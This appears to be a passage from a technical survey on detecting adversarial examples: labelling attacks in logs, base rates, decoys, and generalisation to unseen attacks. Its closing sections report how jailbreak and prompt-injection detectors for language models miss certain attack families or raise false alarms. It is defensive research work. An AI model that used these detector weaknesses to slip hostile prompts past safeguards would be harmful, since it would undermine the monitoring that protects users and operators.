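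Yuan and colleagues also looked for computed adversarial examples by searching for images with barely visible changes that fooled all four filters. They found none. To check that their system could detect such images, they made 200 Carlini-Wagner examples that fooled Yahoo's filter, and the system caught 196. However, an attack computed against one filter may not fool the other three, so the search could have missed attacks aimed at a single filter. The search also covered only two platforms over a few months in 2018.

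### Production logs and the base-rate problem

Production logs can contain real attacks, but the adversarial inputs in them are unlabelled. Using an existing detector's alarms as labels fails because adversarial inputs are rare.

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. The detector flags 95 adversarial inputs and 49,995 clean ones, so 0.19% of its 50,090 alarms are correct. If a defender used these alarms as labels to train the next detector, about 99.8% of the examples labelled adversarial would be clean.

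Yuan and colleagues' counts give a rough idea of how common altered images can be on real platforms. The counts include a small check of about 80,000 Twitter images, which found six altered ones. The last column shows what share of alarms would be real if the same detector ran on each platform.

| Platform | Altered images found, per million | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|
| Sina Weibo | 4,187 | 7.4% |
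| Baidu Tieba | 890 | 1.7% |
| Twitter | 75 | 0.14% |

The true rates were probably somewhat different, because the search missed some altered images and covered only popular posts. But even on Weibo, more than 90% of alarms would be false. With 100 adversarial inputs per million, the detector could flag only about one clean input in 10,500 for half its alarms to be real.

The same problem makes a balanced test set misleading. Yuan and colleagues tested their system on 250 altered and 250 other images. It flagged 233 images, and 212 of those were altered, so its precision was 91%. The 21 false alarms are 8.4% of the other images. At that rate, the full search would have produced about 340,000 false alarms, but it flagged only 4,353 images in total. The test images were evidently not typical of the crawl, so the 91% precision doesn't apply to the 4,353 flagged images.

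**Human review.** At ten seconds per alarm, checking all 50,090 alarms would take 139 hours, or almost an hour and a half for each real attack. Reviewers would also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would add about 500 clean inputs to the 95 real attacks, and 84% of the confirmed labels would be wrong.

More basically, a reviewer may not be able to see a small perturbation. They can tell that the classifier mislabelled a photograph of a cat, but not whether an attacker caused the mistake. A classifier that is 95% accurate on clean inputs makes about 50,000 ordinary mistakes per million, compared with at most 100 caused by attacks in the example above. Human review therefore works best for crude edits like the ones Yuan and colleagues found.

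**Agreement and disagreement between models.** A defender can reduce alarms by requiring two detectors to agree. If two detectors with the error rates above made independent mistakes, they would both flag about 90 attacks and 2,500 clean inputs, so 3.5% of the joint alarms would be attacks. With three independent detectors, about 41% would be. In practice, detectors often make mistakes on the same unusual images, so the gain would be smaller.

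A defender can also use disagreement between classifiers. Yuan and colleagues search for images that their own classifier labels explicit but at least one existing filter does not. The search took 2.3 seconds per image on their test machine, or about 108 days for the whole collection. More or faster processors would reduce this time.

**Alerts from other systems.** A separate security system can supply labels automatically. The clearest evidence comes from intrusion detection, so it applies to adversarial examples only by analogy. Lin, Guo and Chen (2024), in *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model*, trained a model on 30 million commands from about 100,000 machines, using a commercial system's alerts as labels. They set the new model's threshold to catch nearly everything the commercial system caught. Of the additional commands the new model flagged,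 83.2% were real intrusions.

A model trained on imperfect alerts can therefore find attacks that the original system missed. But Lin and colleagues warn that a command labelled "benign" may be malicious. One of their methods ignores the "benign" labels and scores each command by its similarity to the nearest known malicious one. Its additional detections were less reliable, and only 56.9% were real intrusions.

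**Query histories.** An attacker who can only query the classifier may send it many slightly different versions of one image. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) studies defences that store past queries and reject new ones that are too similar. A defender could use the same records to find likely attacks. Most of these images would be failed attempts, so the defender would have to check which ones changed the classifier's answer. An innocent user who uploads several edits of one photograph would have a similar query history.

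**User reports and account bans.** Reports are easy to collect, but users report content they notice and object to, and many won't notice a misclassification. Platforms differ in how many offending accounts they ban. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted the altered images. On Weibo, 399 of 472 such accounts were still active, so labels based on bans would have missed most of them. Some of the accounts were legitimate ones that spammers had taken over, so labelling every image from a banned account as adversarial could also mislabel images the original owners had posted.

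### Attacks that nobody noticed

Even perfect reviewers can't label attacks they never see. Logs therefore give a biased sample of attacks, limited to those the existing system already flags as suspicious.

Suppose two attacks, A and B, are equally common, and the current detector catches 95% of A and 5% of B. Reviewers confirm every real attack among its alarms. For every 100 attacks, they label 47.5 examples of A and 2.5 of B, on average. A new detector that catches every A and no B would catch 95% of the labelled examples but only 50% of the attacks in real traffic. Collecting more logs in the same way would not fix this, because the new labels would have the same 19-to-1 ratio of A to B.

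The phishing company's review process could produce this bias. The company sent pages to experts when its detector was uncertain, so a page that the detector confidently labelled harmless would not have entered the sample. BIM often makes an image classifier very confident in the wrong answer, and similar attacks on a phishing detector could escape review.

Yuan and colleagues' search also misses altered images that have no readable contact details, because its first step filters them out. On the test set, the system missed 38 of the 250 altered images, 26 of them because it failed to find the text. Its examples therefore come disproportionately from advertisers whose text was easy to detect.

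A random audit can reveal this kind of bias, but it requires reviewing many inputs. In the example with 100 adversarial inputs per million, the detector misses five attacks among about 950,000 unflagged inputs. A reviewer would have to check roughly 190,000 of those inputs to find one missed attack, assuming the reviewer could recognise it. Random audits are more practical if they concentrate on inputs where a mistake would be costly, such as large payments, though this introduces its own selection bias.

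Missed attacks harm a collection of adversarial examples more than a collection of clean ones. If a defender labelled all million inputs "clean", only 0.01% of the labels would be wrong, which would rarely affect training much unless the attacks were concentrated in a few kinds of input.

A defender can also overestimate how many different attacks its logs contain. In the largest advertising campaign that Yuan and colleagues found, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variants of the same picture. Across all the campaigns, 3,981 of the 4,353 altered images shared explicit content with at least one other image. A defender should therefore keep each campaign entirely in either the training set or the test set.

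Attackers can deliberately distort the labels too. ATLAS describes an incident in which someone used a code-rewriting program to create many variants of one ransomware family, then uploaded them to VirusTotal, a platform where people share suspicious files. Some of the variants couldn't run, but they still received the family's label. A detector trained on such files could learn to recognise the rewriting program instead of the ransomware.

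### Decoy systems

A decoy is a system that serves no real customers and exists to attract attackers. For an image classifier, it could be a copy of the public service at an address that ordinary users have no reason to visit. Anything sent there is suspicious, so the defender can use the address as a rough label.

The main benefit of a decoy is a higher base rate. Suppose 100 of a decoy's 10,000 inputs are adversarial. The detector with a 95% TPR and a 5% FPR would raise 590 alarms, of which 95, or 16%, would be real. On the public service, only 95 of 50,090 alarms were real. Reviewers would still have to check each alarm, because search engines, curious visitors and researchers also send inputs to unfamiliar services. Attackers often send ordinary images first to learn how a classifier behaves, so reviewers can't assume that every image from an attacker's address is adversarial.

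Decoys are hard to make convincing. An attacker who wants to post an advertisement or commit fraud gains nothing from fooling a service with no users or money behind it. A decoy is therefore more likely to attract automated probing and people testing their tools than the attackers who cause the most damage. A decoy that runs a close copy of the real classifier also gives attackers a place to practise, and one that runs a weaker copy would collect attacks that might not work on the real classifier.

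None of the field studies above used a decoy, so they don't show how many adversarial examples one would collect. A defender could run a decoy for a fixed period and compare its confirmed attacks with those from the production logs. Attacks that appear only on the decoy might be ones the production system misses, or ones attackers never use against real targets.

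## Do examples of past attacks prepare a detector for the next one?

A defender with labelled examples of several attacks can train one detector on all of them, combine detectors that each learned one attack, or update a detector with the first few examples of a new attack. The first two approaches improve average scores, but mostly against attacks related to those the defender already has examples of. In a network intrusion study that held out whole families of attacks from training, most of the detectors missed the majority of the held-out families.

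### Training on many attacks

Moayeri and Feizi compared training a detector on a few examples of many attacks with training it on many examples of one. Their detector, SimCat, is a logistic regression on the features of SimCLR, an image encoder trained on unlabelled photographs. Detectors trained on 100 examples of a single attack averaged 64.7% accuracy on seven other attacks, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained on five examples from each of seven attacks, or 35 in total, averaged 66.5% on the eighth. With 20 examples from each, the average was 71.1%.

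The mixture's small advantage at 35 examples came from one single-attack detector that did badly. It was trained only on an attack that alters an image's JPEG coefficients, and its accuracy on the other attacks was 50.2%. The remaining seven single-attack detectors averaged 66.7%, about the same as the mixture, though they were trained on almost three times as many examples. A defender can't tell in advance which attack will transfer badly, so the mixture is still the safer choice. It didn't help when Carlini-Wagner was the unseen attack, where accuracy was 51.5% with five examples of each other attack and 51.1% with 20.

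Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AED-PADA*, select which attacks to train on. They start with ten older attacks, including FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and build the detector as follows:

1. Train a network to place images altered by the same attack close together and images altered by different attacks far apart.
2. Group the ten attacks into clusters by how much their features overlap.
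3. Take one attack from each cluster, choosing the combination that best covers the features of all ten.
4. Train a detector with a separate branch for each selected attack, using both the pixels and a filtered copy of the image that emphasises fine detail.

The last step borrows from domain adaptation, a set of methods for transferring a model from labelled "source" data to different, unlabelled "target" data. The training loss is

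> classification error + distance between source and target features + disagreement between branches on the target

The target should be examples of the new attack, but the defender has none, so Peng and colleagues use a mixture of clean images and examples of all ten known attacks. The detector therefore learns features that hold across the known attacks but never adapts to the new one.

They tested it on seven newer attacks, with a perturbation budget of only 2 brightness levels. The table compares its average accuracy over the seven attacks with that of the best of five older detectors in each case. The single-attack figures are also averaged over ten choices of training attack.

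| Images and classifier | AED-PADA | Best older detector, one training attack | Best older detector, selected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 87.9% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 88.3% | 83.6% | 83.9% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 81.0% | 84.2% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 91.2% | 86.8% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 99.7% | 86.2% | 93.4% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 99.5% | 89.9% | 93.2% |

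More varied training data did not reliably help the older detectors. Across the five detectors and six rows of results, switching from one attack to the selected attacks raised the average in 17 cases and lowered it in 13. A detector based on steganalysis, which looks for traces of hidden signals in pixels, improved every time, while LID lost 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the single-attack detectors had more training images. On CIFAR-10, they had 50,000, compared with 30,000 for detectors trained on three selected attacks.

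The selection step made a modest difference. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, AED-PADA averaged 93.9% when the attacks came from different clusters and 92.2% when they came from the same one. With VGG-16, the gap was 0.4 points. The clusters also changed with the classifier: BIM and PGD, which are closely related, fell into different clusters on ResNet-18 and the same cluster on VGG-16. An attack's design therefore doesn't reliably predict which examples would be redundant.

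None of the seven test attacks is in the training set, but most are closely related to attacks that are. APGD is a self-tuning PGD, ILA-DA extends ILA, and three others add smoothing or momentum to FGSM. This is therefore mostly a test on held-out attacks rather than held-out families.

Some of the results behind the averages are also weak. On SVHN with ResNet-18, AED-PADA's accuracy was 99.73% on five of the attacks, so it wrongly flagged at most 0.54% of clean images. Its 74.5% accuracy on APGD then means it caught only about 49% of those examples. The test set may be part of the problem. Every detector scored below 75% on APGD with SVHN, and some common APGD code returns the original image when the attack fails. If Peng and colleagues kept those outputs, many "adversarial" images were clean.

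AED-PADA performed well at budgets it had not been trained on. After training at 2 levels on CIFAR-10, it averaged 89.9% at 1 level, 97.0% at 4 and 95.2% at 8. LID averaged 56.2% at 1 level. AED-PADA's average dropped further, to 83.0%, when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN.

### What an error bound promises

A theorem from domain adaptation limits how much worse a detector can do on a new attack. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, state it for adversarial examples:

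> error on the new attack ≤ error on the known attacks + d + label disagreement

Label disagreement, the share of inputs that would count as adversarial in one setting and clean in the other, is normally tiny. The important term is d, which is twice the largest difference, over all sets of images, between the known and new attacks' probabilities of producing an image in the set. It ranges from 0, when the attacks produce identical distributions, to 2, when their outputs never overlap.

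Suppose the detector's error on known attacks is 2%, and the largest difference in probability is 10 percentage points. Then d is 0.2, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 22%. When half the inputs are clean, the error rises by half the fall in the detection rate. That fall is at most 10 points, which gives a tighter limit of 7%.

For most pairs of attacks, however, d is probably far too large for the guarantee to be useful. On SVHN, Moayeri and Feizi trained a simple model to tell L2-limited PGD from L-infinity-limited PGD. With 50 examples of each, it was right 81.5% of the time. An accuracy of A implies a largest difference of at least 2A − 1, or 63 points here. The theorem's upper bound on the error is then above 126%, so it rules out nothing. Even the tighter version allows the error to rise by more than 31 points.

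A detector can still work when d is large, because two attacks can be easy to tell apart while both look very unlike clean images. The relevant distance is between the two attacks' features inside the detector, and domain adaptation tries to reduce it. But a defender can't measure that distance without examples of the new attack. AED-PADA reduces the distance among ten known attacks, which doesn't guarantee that a new attack's features will be close to theirs.

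### Combining detectors that each learned one attack

The same paper proposes a way to combine existing detectors without any training data. Each detector k gives a probability qₖ that the input is adversarial. The defender doesn't know which attack is in use, so doesn't know which detector to trust. The minimax rule picks the combined probability q that minimises the worst disagreement with any of them:

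> choose q to minimise the largest KL(qₖ ‖ q) over all detectors k

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Granese and colleagues prove that the solution is a weighted average of the detectors' probabilities, with new weights for every input. They find the weights with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which engineers normally use to compute the capacity of a communication channel.

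With only two possible answers, clean or adversarial, the solution has a simple form. All the weight goes to the lowest probability a and the highest probability b, and

> ln(q / (1 − q)) = (H(a) − H(b)) / (b − a)

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) measures how uncertain a probability is. The detectors in between have no influence:

| Probabilities from four detectors | Plain average | Minimax rule |
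|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 0.02, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The second row shows the rule's advantage. If only one detector can recognise the attack, its alarm still counts for a lot, whereas averaging would dilute it. The third row shows a drawback, since three alarms count for no more than one. The rule also can't distinguish a specialist's correct alarm from a false alarm. It is optimal in the sense that it stays close to every detector's output, but this guarantees accuracy only if the right detector is confident and the others don't raise false alarms.

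Granese and colleagues tested this with four small networks that read only the classifier's raw output scores. They trained all four on PGD attacks with a budget of about 32 brightness levels, varying only the objective that PGD maximised. The table compares their AUROCs on CIFAR-10 with those of NSS, the best supervised detector in MEAD. The scores follow MEAD's rule that a detector must catch every successful attack in a group.

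| Test attacks | Four detectors combined | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| PGD in L1, average over seven budgets | 76.6% | 62.9% |
| DeepFool | 81.6% | 57.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 86.1% | 66.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 53.4% | 56.4% |
| Spatial transformation | 82.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD, FGSM and BIM, 8 levels | 82.3% | 83.0% |
| PGD, FGSM and BIM, 16 levels | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| PGD, FGSM, BIM and Square Attack, 32 levels | 88.9% | 9.4% |

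The combination did much better on several unseen attacks, including DeepFool and HopSkipJump. It was close to chance on Carlini-Wagner, and no weighting of the four detectors can add information that none of them captures. The 79.5-point gain in the last row is mostly due to NSS's failure on Square Attack.

A comparison with NSS also can't show whether the minimax weights are better than a plain average of the same four scores, because NSS uses different features and was trained at a smaller budget. When the four networks were trained at a budget of 8 levels instead of 32, their combined AUROC on the 8-level group fell from 82.3% to 67.2%. A defender would have to choose that budget without seeing the test attacks.

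### Learning from a few examples of the new attack

Once a defender has found a new attack, even a handful of examples can help. Moayeri and Feizi trained SimCat on small numbers of house-number images altered by a single version of PGD, each with its clean original, and tested it on the same attack:

| Test attack | 2 examples | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD in L-infinity, 8 levels | 77.3% | 82.5% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
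| PGD in L2, budget 1.0 | 63.3% | 71.9% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 85.7% |

These are attack-aware accuracies, and they are impressive for so little data. SimCat learns quickly because the encoder is fixed and only about 2,000 weights need training. But if the error rate at five examples were the same for clean and adversarial images, the first detector would wrongly flag 17.5% of clean inputs. That could be accurate enough to select images for human review after an incident, but not to reject them automatically.

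The small detectors were trained from scratch, so their results don't show how much examples of older attacks would have helped. In a separate experiment that comes closer to updating an existing detector, Moayeri and Feizi took a SimCat detector trained on 25 examples of each of eight attacks and repeatedly retrained it on attacks that targeted both the detector and the classifier. The updates raised its detection rate on such attacks from 39% to 72%, while its accuracy on the original eight attacks stayed at about 73%. They kept the original data in every round and averaged the old and new weights. Without the averaging, the result was worse than with no update.

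An update can also make a detector worse at recognising other attacks. The clearest evidence comes from detectors of jailbreak prompts. One of them, MTK, compares each prompt's internal representation with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. *Beyond AUROC* tested MTK after replacing 200 of the malicious references with prompts resembling one jailbreak family, SAA. As a control, it replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. It reset the threshold each time to give a 5% false positive rate.

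| Language model | SAA caught: control | SAA caught: after update | Other 11 families: control | Other 11 families: after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the update fixed a near-total failure but lost six or seven points elsewhere. On Mistral, it fixed nothing and removed most of the detector's coverage of other families. Such trade-offs are likely when the false positive rate is fixed, because flagging a new region of inputs uses some of the allowed false alarms. Defenders should therefore keep the old examples and retest every older attack after each update.

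### Holding out whole families of intrusions

Network intrusion detection has large public collections of labelled attacks that differ in purpose as well as method. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a dataset of traffic from attacks that researchers staged on a test network. Each input is a flow, one connection described by 82 numbers such as its duration and packet sizes. Zaro trained four kinds of detector on five attack families, set each threshold for 1% false positives, and tested on the sixth. The results are averages over five random seeds:

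| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
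| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

When the attack family was in the training data, all four detectors caught at least 99.9% of its attacks. When it was left out, the random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, kept much more of that performance than the two neural networks.

Training on one attack family helped detectors catch a related one, but not equally in both directions. Every detector trained on ordinary denial-of-service attacks caught distributed ones. When trained on distributed attacks, the neural networks caught about 4% of ordinary ones. A defender who tested only the first direction would have wrongly concluded that the two families were interchangeable.

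The averages hide large differences between seeds, which changed the sample of training flows and the model's starting point. The transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of port scans with two seeds and about a quarter with the other three. The botnet and web-attack rows use only 221 and 32 test flows per seed, but the port-scan row uses 2,309, so a small test set can't explain the variation in port-scan results.

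These failures barely showed in AUROC. The random forest and XGBoost had nearly equal averages on unseen families, 96.3% and 96.6%, yet the random forest caught almost twice as many attacks at a 1% false positive rate. An autoencoder trained only on harmless traffic had an AUROC of 90% but caught 4.6% of attacks at that rate, because most attacks looked less unusual than the oddest 1% of harmless flows. The supervised detectors all did better than the autoencoder on average, so training on examples of other attack families helped.

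Zaro originally planned to use slightly altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones, and added the held-out families only as a check. The altered attacks turned out to be a poor substitute, since the four detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of moderately altered attacks in the worst case. Many cross-attack tests on images are arguably closer to this easier test, because they change the loss or add momentum to an attack that otherwise works the same way.

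On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest averaged 83.3% on unseen families, XGBoost 71.0% and the convolutional network 28.5%. The models ranked in the same order as on the first dataset, but XGBoost scored 31 points higher, so neither set of scores reliably predicts performance on another network. It is even less certain how far the scores apply to image detectors, because intrusion families are defined by the attacker's goal, while image attack families are defined by how the attack works.

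### New jailbreaks and changes in ordinary traffic

*Beyond AUROC* tests four main detectors, including a linear probe, which is a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations. The probe resembles the older supervised detectors for images. It was trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, none of them from the 12 jailbreak families in the test. The first three columns of results are averages over those families, with thresholds set on real users' prompts. For the last column, the threshold was set on 200 curated instructions instead, with a target of 5% false positives.

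| Language model | AUROC | Caught at 5% FPR | Caught at 1% FPR | Harmless user prompts flagged with the curated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 95.0% | 70.5% | 36.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3 | 93.8% | 68.3% | 41.6% | 12.4% |
| Mistral | 88.1% | 50.6% | 28.6% | 16.6% |
| Vicuna | 88.9% | 40.3% | 18.8% | 16.4% |

The wrong threshold also made the probe look more capable. On Llama-2, the probe caught 95.4% of jailbreaks with the curated threshold, but only because it was flagging a fifth of ordinary users' prompts. Setting the threshold on real traffic reduced the detection rate to 70.5%. A defender can make this correction without examples of new attacks, as long as the traffic is mostly harmless.

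A detector much simpler than the probe, which measures how improbable the text is, caught only 9% to 17% of jailbreaks on average at a 1% false positive rate. But on three of the four models, it caught every SAA prompt, while the probe caught none. Combining detectors that use different signals therefore looks more promising than combining several that use the same one, as the four PGD networks did.

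Shire and Kim (2026) also focus mainly on changes in harmless inputs. Their benchmark, *PIDS-Bench*, tests detectors of prompt injection, an attack in which text supplied to a language model is meant to override its instructions. One detector had an F1 above 98% on new prompts from the same sources as its training data, but it flagged about a third of 872 harmless prompts that discussed security topics.

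Moving the threshold didn't solve this. Shire and Kim looked for a threshold that kept F1 at 95% or more while flagging at most 10% of those prompts, but found none for any of their three trained detectors, with any of five random seeds. The lowest average false positive rates the detectors could reach were between 23% and 28%.

They then added harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data of two of the detectors. False alarms nearly disappeared on test prompts written in the same style but remained common on prompts from public sources, and adding more examples of the same kind did not close the gap. Changes of subject also caused both missed attacks and false alarms. One detector caught only 43.5% of injections in prompts about code, and another flagged 25.2% of harmless legal prompts while catching as many attacks as before. Clean training examples, like attack examples,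 can therefore go out of date.
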